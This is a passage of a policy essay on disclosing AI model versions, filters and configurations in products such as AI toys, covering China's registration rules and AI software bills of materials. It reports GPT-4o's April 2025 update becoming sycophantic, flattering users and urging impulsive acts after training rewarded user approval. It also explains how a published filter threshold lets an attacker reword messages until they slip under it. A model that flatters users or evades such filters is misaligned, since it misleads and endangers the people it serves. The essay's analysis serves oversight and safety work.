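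The system prompt is one of these. Kumma called the tester "little buddy", so FoloToy had presumably instructed the model to talk to a small child. Such an instruction sets a tone, but it does not tell the model which subjects to refuse. FoloToy could have stated publicly whether its prompt listed forbidden subjects, and could have given the full text to a regulator in confidence.

OpenAI told PIRG that it offers its customers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not find out whether toymakers must use them, or whether they do. FoloToy could have used a line or two to name its filter and say whether it checks the child's words, the bear's words or both. The exact thresholds are better shared only with regulators and testers, since publishing them would help people phrase messages to get past the filter. Filters also have versions. OpenAI released "omni-moderation-latest"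 in September 2024, but the name, like the model aliases, contains no date.

Kumma's box could also have easily said that the toy had no age setting and no time limit. Parents would easily understand both facts, and neither is much of a trade secret. Curio's rocket and Miko 3 both had an age setting, which the testers set to five. Kumma would hold a conversation for an hour, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion but left little room for a conversation to drift.

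FoloToy needed to disclose the menu of models separately. If an owner switches the bear from GPT-4o to Mistral Large, a label reading "GPT-4o" becomes false for that bear. FoloToy could have listed the available models and said which ones it had tested with children's questions. It could also have locked the menu.

Testers would also want to know the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. With more randomness, they have to ask the same question more times before they can trust a good result.

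Some failures come from parts other than the model and its safeguards. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its name as "CS GO", the abbreviation for a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over, and then chatted about the game with a supposed five-year-old. The speech recogniser was at fault, so even a perfect record of the language model and its filters would not have shown an investigator the cause.

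A duty to declare that safeguards exist would also be too easy to meet. Every AI toy that Common Sense Media (2026) tested had guardrails around sensitive topics, yet 27% of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children. Buyers would learn more from test results, if the product maker named the model, settings and conversation length it had tested.

In PIRG's tests, Curio's toy rocket refused most of the questions that Kumma, FoloToy's bear, answered. Murray and colleagues think at least three of the four toys they bought relied partly on OpenAI's technology. The rocket and the bear probably used the same model with different safeguards, but Curio has not said which model it uses, so the rocket may have had a different one. The ChatGPT update provides a cleaner comparison.

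### The April 2025 update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. The fifth, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

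The problem came from training. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so this score sometimes rewarded agreement. OpenAI had also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

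OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. By Sunday 27 April, its staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about a day later.

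OpenAI says its new system prompt removed much of the harm before it restored the old model. This is the best evidence from either incident that configuration matters, because the company changed the instructions while the model stayed the same. However, OpenAI has not published measurements to support its own assessment, and the prompt was only a partial fix, since the company still went ahead with the rollback.

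About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. All of them saw the same name, GPT-4o, before, during and after the update.

### What a company downstream could have known

Companies building on OpenAI's models could request GPT-4o under several names. "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" was a dated snapshot. "gpt-4o" was an alias for that snapshot, according to *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on the company's developer forum. "chatgpt-4o-latest" pointed to whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using at the time.

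If the Fernleaf homework app had used either of the first two names, its owl would apparently have behaved the same all week, and a parent who read about the scandal and saw "GPT-4o" on Fernleaf's label would have worried needlessly. If the app had used "chatgpt-4o-latest", the owl might have started praising wrong answers on the Friday and stopped on the Tuesday. According to OpenAI's description of the alias, it should have carried the update, but the company's two accounts of the episode discuss only ChatGPT, not the alias.

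Fernleaf would have had no warning. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and later admitted that its release notes had said too little. The previous update, in March, did reach "chatgpt-4o-latest", and OpenAI told developers so, but Willison noted that the release notes for it were a single tweet. Fortune quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blaming "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates for the flattery, so the trouble may have begun with the March update, weeks before 24 April.

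It would have been hard to reconstruct events afterwards. In another forum thread, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asks when "gpt-4o" began pointing to its current snapshot. The reply lists the snapshot each alias points to but not the dates, which an investigator would need.

At least one downstream company seems to have been confused about whether the problem affected it. The maker of the chat app ChadGPT told its users in *GPT-4o’s Sycophancy Slip-Up* that the flaw affected every platform using OpenAI's models through the API, including its own. In the next sentence, it said the app gave them access to "ChatGPT-4.1". GPT-4.1 is a different model from GPT-4o, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts of the incident suggests that the update affected it.

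Fernleaf could have protected itself by testing. If it had sent the owl the same 50 wrongly answered worksheets every night and counted how often the owl praised them, it might have noticed a jump by Saturday. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes and describe their known limitations. Such a notice in April 2025 would have told Fernleaf when the model changed, but it would not have mentioned flattery, because OpenAI did not know about that problem.

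### Nine failures in forty products

A fault in one product's safeguards should affect that product but not others that use the same model, whereas a fault in the model should show up in products from many companies, probably starting at about the same time. Regulators can look for a model fault this way only if they know which version of the model each product runs, much as a safety agency has to know which cars contain a supplier's part.

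In a hypothetical case, a regulator monitors 40 AI products for children and receives reports that 9 of them have given the same kind of dangerous answer. Without knowing which model version each product uses, the regulator knows only that about a fifth of the products have failed. It then orders every company to declare its version and learns that 10 of the products run on one version, called version A.

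| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Other versions | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| All products | 9 | 31 | 40 |

The failure rate is 60% on version A and 10% elsewhere. If the version made no difference, we would expect a quarter of the nine failures, or 2.25, on version A, but there were six. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of getting six or more there by chance.

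The test takes the totals as fixed and counts the ways to choose which 9 of the 40 products fail. There are 273,438,880, all equally likely if the version is irrelevant. Exactly six failures on version A requires choosing 6 of its 10 products (210 ways) and 3 of the other 30 (4,060 ways), which makes 852,600 combinations. Seven failures on version A can happen in 52,200 ways, eight in 1,350 and nine in 10. These add up to 906,160, and dividing by the total gives 0.0033, or about 1 in 300. The test is one-sided because it counts only results with at least six failures on version A, not results with surprisingly few.

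This works only if the declarations are precise. Suppose the companies had declared only a family name such as "GPT-4o", which covered 25 products, including all ten on version A. If 8 of those 25 had failed, against 1 of the other 15, the same test would give a probability of about 0.07, which is weak evidence. False declarations cause a similar problem. If two of the six failing products on version A were really running something else, the true figures would be 4 failures out of 8 for version A and 5 out of 32 for the rest, and the probability would rise to about 0.06.

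The 0.003 figure is the probability of a cluster this large if the version is irrelevant and nothing else ties the failures together, not the probability that version A is irrelevant. The regulator may also have picked version A because it had so many failures. If the 40 products were split evenly among four versions, the probability that at least one version would have six or more failures is four times as high, about 0.013. That is still low, but the regulator may go on to compare hosts, filter suppliers and countries, and each comparison is another opportunity to find a cluster by luck.

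The bigger problem is that products on the same version may have other things in common, such as how people use them. Suppose 12 of the 40 are talking companions and 28 are homework apps, and only the companions fail, because children talk to them for an hour at a time. Eight of the companions run on version A, and 6 of those fail. The other four run on other versions, and 3 of those fail. The failure rate among companions is 75% in both groups, so the version has no effect, but the table above would be the same.

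The users may be the common factor. If version A is cheap and six small companies have used it in apps for teenagers, a trick for bypassing the safeguards could spread through one online group and work on all six apps within a weekend. Fisher's test would count these as six independent failures, although they are closer to one.

Failures are also reported unevenly. Suppose 60% of products fail on every version, so that 6 of the 10 on version A and 18 of the 30 on other versions have failed. If journalists have been testing the version A products since a scandal, they may find all six failures there, while only 3 of the other 18 come to light. The regulator receives the same nine reports as before. Something like this is plausible for AI toys, since PIRG returned to Kumma after the first scandal but has never examined most toys.

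So the declared versions give the regulator a good reason to look at version A first. The regulator can then test version A by sending it the failing conversations without any company's prompt or filters, and do the same with other versions. It can also put version A behind the safeguards of a product that has not failed. If version A keeps failing where the others don't, the model is the likely cause. If the failures disappear behind better safeguards, the six companies also need to improve theirs.

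Those experiments need the old version. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days, and LLM Reference, a directory of models, lists "chatgpt-4o-latest" as retired on 17 February 2026. People outside the company now have no public model on which to rerun a conversation from that April weekend.

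## China's rule that apps must name their registered model

China already requires apps that offer generative AI to the public to show their model's name and an official number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, restates this duty when it updates its public list of AI services, most recently in its 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The duty applies regardless of a model's country of origin, unlike the website notices about Chinese models that the Trump administration has discussed.

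The rule's legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in 2023. The procedures apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (roughly, those that could influence what large numbers of people think or do). A company offering such a service follows one of two tracks.

A company that offers its own model needs what the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) calls a filing. The provincial internet office checks the documents and tests the model, the CAC repeats the review nationally, and a successful company receives a filing number. If a company's app only calls a model that already has a filing, usually through an API, the company needs a registration instead. The local office handles the registration and issues an "online launch number".

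### Registering a dictionary

NetEase Youdao Dictionary, a widely used dictionary and language-learning app, appears among the registrations for May and June 2026. Sabio describes the usual route for such an app in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. The guide comes from AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with registration and so has some interest in making it look difficult, but the guide is unusually specific.

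A company in Youdao's position starts by finding its model on the CAC's list. It has to match the exact filed name, not just the brand, along with the company that filed it and the filing number. It must then check that the filing covers the version it is buying.

The company then applies to its local internet office, which for Youdao is Beijing's. There is no standard national checklist, but a typical application includes the model's name, developer and filing number, the contract for using it, and an explanation of the app's prompts, knowledge bases and plug-ins. The company also submits its safety test questions and results, and describes how it blocks illegal content.

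In its guide to filing and registration, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau asks for two kinds of test account, one with the company's added content review switched on and one with it off. An official can put the same question to both and see whether the model or the filter is at fault. Nobody outside FoloToy could do this with its talking bear, Kumma. Companies that register an app skip the safety assessment report that a full filing requires.

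The local office tests the app, may ask for changes, and then issues the launch number. Sabio advises allowing several weeks to several months. A full filing may not take much longer, at least in Beijing, where officials had cut the average to two months by February, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

### What the dictionary's users see

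Youdao must give its users a model name and a number, which together fit on one line. Users can look up the number on the CAC's list to find the company behind the model.

The short public label that names the model does not have to include the model's version, the system prompt or the filters. The local office may hold a description of all three in a long confidential file. A parent can't tell from the label whether the app has a filter for children, or what the filter blocks.

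She also won't hear about most changes. If a developer updates a model under the same filed name, the line on the product page stays correct, as it would with an alias. Sabio tells companies to reassess their registration when they add a model, a knowledge source or a high-risk function, but there is no clear threshold for reporting an ordinary update. In September and October the CAC recorded a change to one of the more than 1,100 filings already on its list, which the notice doesn't identify. Chinese developers surely updated more than one model in those two months, so either most updates don't count as changes to a filing or companies aren't reporting them.

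Officials also differ on how firm the display duty is. The CAC's notice uses *ying* (应), which can mean "should" or "must", while Guangzhou's guide says companies "may" (*ke*, 可) display their numbers.

### Fine-tuning and the filed name

Suppose Fernleaf launches in China on Alibaba's Qwen. If it sends pupils' questions to a filed version of Qwen with a prompt about a patient owl, it can probably register, because prompts and interfaces don't change the model. If it fine-tunes Qwen on marked homework, it will probably need a full filing. Sabio applies this even to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fernleaf would also probably need a filing if it ran an unmodified copy of Qwen on its own servers. It is unclear whether adding a knowledge base of textbook pages for the model to search before answering would require a filing, and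 Sabio suggests asking the local office first.

This is a strict answer to whether a retrained model is still the original, a question raised by Cursor's Composer 2. According to Sabio, almost any change to a model's parameters suggests that a new filing is needed, however little computing power the change took. That seems right for safety, since it would catch a model whose safeguards someone had removed with little computation.

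As a company alters someone else's model more, its customers learn less about that model, even though the regulator learns more. Once Fernleaf has fine-tuned Qwen, it can file the result as "Fernleaf Tutor" and print that name on its product page, because the display duty doesn't mention base models. Cursor could presumably have filed "Composer 2" in the same way, and its users would have learned nothing about Kimi. The regulator's reviewers would still know, since a full filing covers the model's development and training data.

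Filed names often match the product's brand. *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists seven AI services that run on phones and whose filings the CAC announced in July, including Apple Intelligence, Samsung Galaxy AI and Xiaomi's HyperAI. Only the name in Nubia's filing, "Doubao phone model", includes another company's AI brand (Doubao belongs to ByteDance). Merits & Tree also reports that MiniCPM, a small model from the Beijing start-up ModelBest, will ship on several Samsung phones. A Samsung owner couldn't tell from the filed name whether MiniCPM is part of Galaxy AI.

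Apple's Shanghai subsidiary filed "Apple Intelligence" for phones in July and extended the filing to tablets and laptops in November. Phoenix's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Apple trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. Separately, Siri can pass some requests to Qwen, and Qwen can write original text inside Apple's writing tools, according to Phoenix's *苹果平板、笔记本电脑可以使用“Apple智能”了* (2026). Developers have had a test version since 4 November, and Apple plans a public release in December. Users can't tell from the name "Apple Intelligence" whether Apple's model or Qwen wrote an answer. Apps must display the name of every filed service they use, so Apple arguably has to name Qwen as well.

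Names on the registration track can also mislead. The home-appliance maker Gree has registered a "Gree intelligent model", but registration is for apps that call an existing model, so Gree probably didn't develop the underlying model. Beijing's version of the disclosure rule, given in Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), requires the name and filing number of the filed model. The CAC's national wording allows "filed or registered" services and either kind of number. Gree, which is in Guangdong, could perhaps satisfy the national wording by showing its own product's name and launch number, which wouldn't tell customers whose model they were using.

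### The numbers and the 2026 campaign

The CAC's list has grown quickly. The 2025 totals below come from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The February 2026 total comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), the June total from Sabio, and the October total from the CAC.

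| Date | Filed services | Registered apps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

There are fewer registered apps than filed services, which is strange because one model can support hundreds of apps. Part of the explanation must be that companies that fine-tune a model, or run an open-weight one themselves, file instead of registering. Tools that only a company's own employees use are also generally exempt, so DoorDash's code-review system would not need a number. But 955 still seems too few to cover every public app in China that calls someone else's model. Registration also seems to depend a good deal on the local office. Jiemian's *上海市新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that Shanghai had 264 registered apps by 9 November, more than a quarter of the national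 total at the end of October.

The CAC evidently thinks many companies have not complied. In April 2026 it began a campaign against "chaos" in AI applications, and the first target it named was failure to file or register. Other targets included weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by early July local offices had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That is almost nine times the number of services and apps on the CAC's list at the end of June.

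However, the 14,000 figure covers every kind of violation. The CAC did not say how many of these products lacked a filing or registration, or how many apps had a number but failed to display it. Someone could find out with fairly little work by checking the product pages of a few hundred Chinese apps for the line, as Georgiou and colleagues did with privacy policies.

Registration counts are better evidence that the campaign pushed companies to register their apps. They registered 117 in the four months to the end of June and 357 in the next four, about three times as many, while new filings rose by only a third. A growing market would probably have raised both, so the sharper rise in registrations suggests that companies were belatedly registering apps already on sale.

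App stores also put pressure on product makers. Huawei added a check for filings and AI-content labels to its store's review process. This probably enforces the rule more effectively than sending officials to look for unregistered apps, because a product maker must pass the store's review to reach most of its customers. The campaign's second phase has different priorities, including false information, impersonation and harm to minors, and Xinhua's account of it doesn't mention registration.

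### A licence with a label attached

The system applies to services that could influence public opinion, and reviewers want to see lists of blocked keywords, so informing consumers is not its main purpose. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC), describes "extensive political and ideological controls" on generative AI, which increasingly affect how companies design their systems. When officials test an app's filters, they check for political speech as well as advice about knives and matches.

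A filing therefore works as a licence. An app that calls an overseas model with no Chinese filing can't ordinarily use the registration track, even if a Chinese company operates it. Filing also affects subsidies. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area refunds up to half of what local organisations spend on AI models, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, but only for models filed with the CAC, according to its *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026). To a Chinese user, the number on a product page mostly shows that the government has allowed the service.

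Another country could copy the list and the label without the licence. Model developers would enter each model in a public register and automatically receive a number, without any official judging the content, and product makers would display that number. A model would then have the same number whichever company hosted it. The register would also need a separate number for each version and an entry for the base model, both of which China's public label lacks. A regulator who learned of a flaw in one version could then list the products that use that version or a model built on it. The CAC should already be able to do this for registered apps, though only by model, not by version, because each app's registration application includes the filing number of the underlying model.

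Enforcement would be harder to copy. Huawei has a strong reason to reject an app without a number, because the app may be unlawful. If a missing number meant only incomplete paperwork, a store might not check for one unless the law made the store responsible.

The total of 955 registered apps doesn't show how many product makers would have chosen to name their model, because they had to register or stay out of the market. Supporters of disclosure might still cite the total as proof that naming a model does product makers little harm. The list includes apps from an insurer, a fund manager, two hospitals and a ride-hailing company, and none of them seems to have suffered for it.

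## Software ingredient lists and their extension to AI

China's register links an app to a model. Security engineers elsewhere have been working on a more detailed record for ordinary software, the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. Programmers usually build products from libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries contain further libraries, so an SBOM is nested and can run to hundreds of entries. Governments have begun to extend the idea to AI models.

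### Searching for Log4j

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of events such as failed logins. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by sending it a line of text, such as a user name or a chat message. If the program logged the text, Log4j could treat part of it as an instruction, fetch code from an address the attacker chose, and run it.

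Companies that knew where they had Log4j could update it easily. Many didn't know, because it was part of another library in a product they had bought. Suppose a hospital runs 300 programs from 80 suppliers. Without SBOMs, its security team has to write to all 80 and wait for answers. If the team has SBOMs in a database, it can search for Log4j versions 2.0 to 2.14.1 and list the affected programs within minutes. It can then disconnect the most exposed ones and press their suppliers for updates.

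Within days, researchers found that the first fix, version 2.15.0, was incomplete in some configurations. The hospital would have had to search again, this time including 2.15.0. That search takes seconds with a database, but without one the hospital would have had to send another round of letters.

The search shows that a program contains Log4j, but not whether an attacker can reach it. For example, the supplier may have switched off the dangerous feature. Suppliers can report this in a separate machine-readable notice, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA also wants SBOMs to be complete enough that customers who don't find a component listed can conclude that its flaw doesn't affect them. This standard is demanding because a single missing entry can give customers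 false reassurance.

A regulator holding lists for every AI toy could search them for a faulty model snapshot in the same way.

### What US agencies ask for

In May 2021, a few months before the Log4j flaw, President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that required the Commerce Department to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM. One of the department's agencies did so in July. CISA and 17 partner agencies, most of them from other countries, replaced that document on 29 July 2026. The new version increased the number of data fields from 7 to 17, and the additions include a hash (the fingerprint of a file), the component's licence and the tool that produced the list.

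A change in how SBOM authors report missing information matters more for AI. Under the 2021 version, they could mark it as a "known unknown". CISA now asks them to state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it. Fernleaf might not know which earlier model its rented model came from. Cursor knew that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 and didn't mention it. Under the old rule, a reader of the two companies' SBOMs might not have been able to tell these cases apart.

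CISA did not add any fields for AI, but it warned about cloud software, which changes so often that sending a new SBOM after every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. A product that reaches its model through an alias has the same problem, and its maker may not know that a new SBOM is due.

Federal agencies can ask for SBOMs, but the White House doesn't make them. Under a Biden-era rule, agencies had to collect a form from the producers of certain software, who attested to their own security practices, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, ended that requirement in January 2026. In OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), its director called the old process "unproven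 and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware, and they may write contracts that oblige a supplier to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the SBOM should describe what is actually running in production. (Some other rules do require SBOMs, including those for certain medical devices in the US and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.)

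The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy through, has written a separate clause for AI. The March draft would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, is narrower and generally leaves out AI that contractors use only internally, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Will mentions no duty to name the model inside a product that the government buys.

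The clause gives a contractor seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its output more biased or less accurate. An SBOM would probably reveal none of these changes. A contractor can only report what it knows, so GSA also requires it to pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop or operate a model handling government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A host that changed its filters should therefore have to report the change.

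Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes four roles in the June draft of GSA's AI contract clause: the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it, the one that configures it with system prompts and guardrails, and the one that sells the finished product. GSA dropped these definitions from the final clause. They would have been useful in a declaration because each company could have answered for the part it controls.

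### The G7's list for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. It sorts the elements into seven clusters, which supplement an ordinary SBOM:

- **Metadata** describes the list itself, including who made it and when.
- **System level properties** cover the whole product, its components and how data moves between them.
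- **Models** covers each model in the product.
- **Datasets properties** covers the data that developers used to train and test the models.
- **Infrastructure** covers the software and hardware needed to run the product.
- **Security properties** covers defences, certifications and known vulnerabilities.
- **Key performance indicators** covers measures such as uptime and resistance to manipulation.

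The clusters contain 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson put the total at 48. Thirteen of them describe the model.

The **name** is the one the developer chose, and authors can include alternatives. The **identifier** lets machines look up the model, and the group wants authors to include every identifier a model has. This would help when a snapshot has different identifiers on different hosts.

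The **version** is the identifier the developer uses to mark a change. If the developer provides none, the author should enter "unknown". The group doesn't discuss aliases, but "unknown" is often the only honest entry for a product maker that calls a model by an alias.

The **timestamp** records the model's latest update, but the group also lets authors use the official release date, which can be much earlier. For the version of GPT-4o that was flattering ChatGPT users on 26 April 2025, an author could have entered either 25 April 2025 or May 2024, and only the 2025 date would have helped an investigator.

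The **producer** can be several companies, including those that pretrained and fine-tuned the model. The entry for Composer 2 would therefore name both Moonshot and Cursor. CISA's July guidance, which also applies to AI software, allows only one producer per component. An author could satisfy both rules by listing Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 as separate components, each with its own producer.

**Lineage**, the record of which models a model was derived from, has no field of its own. The group puts it under "model description", along with capabilities, known weaknesses and software dependencies. If authors write that entry as prose, a search for every model derived from Kimi K2.5 could easily miss some. The metadata cluster is a better place for lineage because it lets authors record that one component is "largely derived" from another.

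The **hash** has a companion field for the algorithm that produced it. An author without access to the model's files should enter "unknown".

None of the 13 fields is for the host. The host's name could appear in the product's data flow description, which covers outside services, but Friedman and Leiserson's separate entry for a model's supplier is clearer.

### Fernleaf's record

Suppose Fernleaf rents a model called Marram 3 Small from a host called Northpier. Both names are invented, as is the developer, Marram. Fernleaf uses a fixed snapshot and hasn't fine-tuned it. Its entries for the model might look like this:

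| Field | Fernleaf's entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Marram 3 Small |
| Identifier | marram-3-small-20260914 (Marram); np-marram3s-v1 (Northpier) |
| Version | 20260914 |
| Timestamp | Released 14 September 2026; later changes **unknown** |
| Producer | Marram |
| Description | General-purpose chat model, weak at reading diagrams; lineage **unknown** |
| Hash value | **Unknown** |
| Hash algorithm | **Unknown** |
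| Properties | Transformer; number of parameters **unknown** |
| Input-output properties | Text and images in, text out; up to 200,000 tokens |
| Training properties | Link to Marram's model card; further details **unknown** |
| Licence | Link to Marram's commercial terms |
| External references | Link to Marram's model card |

Six of the 13 entries are at least partly unknown. Fernleaf can't compute the hash of a rented model. Marram could supply the lineage and the number of parameters but has chosen not to. Friedman and Leiserson expect such withholding to be common, since many of the largest developers treat lineage as a trade secret and most products use those developers' models. If Fernleaf switched to an alias, the version would become unknown as well.

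Fernleaf copied nearly everything else from Marram's documentation. A talking bear that used the same snapshot, rented from Northpier, could have an identical record, even if it had no filters and talked to children for an hour at a time.

### One line for the filters

Fernleaf's filters would go under "security controls", in the security cluster. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's examples include encryption, access controls, defences against prompt injection (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions) and "input/output filters". The group doesn't mention system prompts, filter thresholds, age settings or limits on session length. These omissions are understandable in a cybersecurity document, which is mainly about protecting the product from attackers, but parents are more worried that the product could harm their child.

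Fernleaf could write "input/output filters, encryption" and reasonably claim to have completed the field. If FoloToy's Kumma bear had any filter, the company could have written the same about it before the scandal.

Friedman and Leiserson complain that "security controls" is too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They also object that the G7's elements are not mandatory and so can't serve as a minimum. The second objection seems weaker, because CISA's minimum elements for ordinary software don't create requirements either.

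The group considered adding a field for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions without a person. It accepted that the field would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including safety rules. The omission would matter little for Fernleaf, but for an assistant that can spend money or unlock a door, the degree of autonomy may matter more than which model it uses.

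The guidance is voluntary, and the group doesn't call for anyone to publish the lists. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, presents the guidance as a guide to what people can reasonably expect from such a list. CISA wants people who need SBOMs to get them promptly, but it accepts access controls. A school district could require Fernleaf's list before buying licences, but a parent would probably never see it.

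### Do the lists help attackers?

A hospital can use an SBOM to learn which programs contain Log4j, and a criminal could learn the same thing from it. Opponents of disclosure sometimes call such lists a roadmap for attackers.

The objection is fairly weak for component names. Attackers didn't need SBOMs to exploit Log4j. They sent the malicious text to servers across the internet and waited to see which ones responded. They can also run tools that detect components in a program's files. A complete list is worth more to a defender, who has to find every vulnerable server, than to an attacker, who needs only one. Once the defender has updated Log4j, an old list showing the vulnerable version is also of little use to anyone else.

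The objection is stronger when an attacker has one target and wants to avoid notice, because reading a public list can't set off an alarm the way sending test messages can. It also matters for products that makers update slowly or never, such as cheap toys. Sharing SBOMs only with customers reduces both risks, though a list that goes to thousands of customers will probably leak.

Much the same applies to disclosing a model's name. An attacker who knows the name can practise on the same model, but only a few dozen models are in wide use, so an attacker who doesn't know it could try the known attacks for each. Hiding the name slows the attacker somewhat, but it may leave a school unable to find out that its app runs on a faulty model.

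Disclosing filter settings, by contrast, can help attackers avoid detection. Suppose Fernleaf's filter gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.80. If Fernleaf publishes the threshold and the name of the filter, and anyone can rent that filter, an attacker can reword a message in private until it scores 0.79 and then send it once, so Fernleaf sees only one ordinary message. Without those details, the attacker has to test messages on Fernleaf itself, leaving a trail of blocked messages that might get the account banned.

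No update can fix this the way one fixed Log4j. A filter makes mistakes at any threshold, and lowering the threshold to 0.60 would block more innocent questions, such as ones about the chemistry of matches. Supporters of openness can answer that a safeguard shouldn't depend on secrecy, and that a patient attacker will find the threshold anyway. This is a good argument for building better filters, but not for publishing the threshold, because parents and schools could do very little with it.

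Fernleaf could still let outsiders see when its settings change. CISA allows an SBOM to include configuration files that matter for security. Fernleaf could put its system prompt and thresholds in one file, list the file with a version and a hash, and mark the contents as withheld. If the owl began praising wrong answers the day after the hash changed, an investigator would know to ask for the file. The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise, someone who already had the prompt could work out the thresholds by hashing it with every plausible value until one matched.

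### How many lists exist, and what is in them

Nobody seems to have good figures on how many companies produce SBOMs or how many customers use them. Friedman and Leiserson report that makers of more than 24 SBOM tools signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and that one tracker listed 88 related standards and regulations in June 2026. There are plenty of tools and rules, then, but these figures don't show how many companies use the tools. CISA says SBOM data has improved enough since 2021 that recipients can expect it to be accurate, but it gives no measurements.

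AI bills of materials are at an earlier stage. Friedman and Leiserson call their practical use "nascent". Several companies sell tools for making them, and the two authors know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years and wants them extended to AI, so he has no obvious reason to understate how widely the AI versions are used.

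*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) provides better evidence on what such lists would contain. The researchers studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These were about 3% of the models on the site. The researchers used a free tool to generate a list for each model from its public page and score the list for completeness.

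The average score was 54 out of 100, and no list scored above 69. These scores overstate the lists' quality, because 20 of the points are for basic features of the file, such as its serial number and format version, and every list got all 20. On average, the lists earned less than half of the other 80 points.

The tool could give a name, version and identifier for every model, which should help anyone who mainly wants to trace a faulty one. About 73% of the lists included a licence and 39% named a dataset. The section on matters such as limitations, test results and ethical considerations was only 20% complete on average. Only 211 of the 97,940 lists had a meaningful description of the model, so few that the tool probably missed many that a person could have found on the page. The tool's field for autonomy was empty in every list.

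Erfan and colleagues generated these lists themselves, so the results don't show what companies give their customers. A company that had fine-tuned a model could add a lot of detail from its own records. But the less popular models that the study left out probably have even worse documentation, and a product maker that rents a closed model has no public repository to scan.

Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments work towards a requirement in stages. Under their model legislation, an official would have 540 days to settle the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials and another 180 days to have them written into contracts. They argue that such a requirement would be easy to enforce, because a buyer can check that a list exists and has the right format. All 97,940 lists in the Hugging Face study would pass that check, so a contract would also have to specify which fields a supplier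 must fill in.

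## Medical devices: component lists and confidential supplier files

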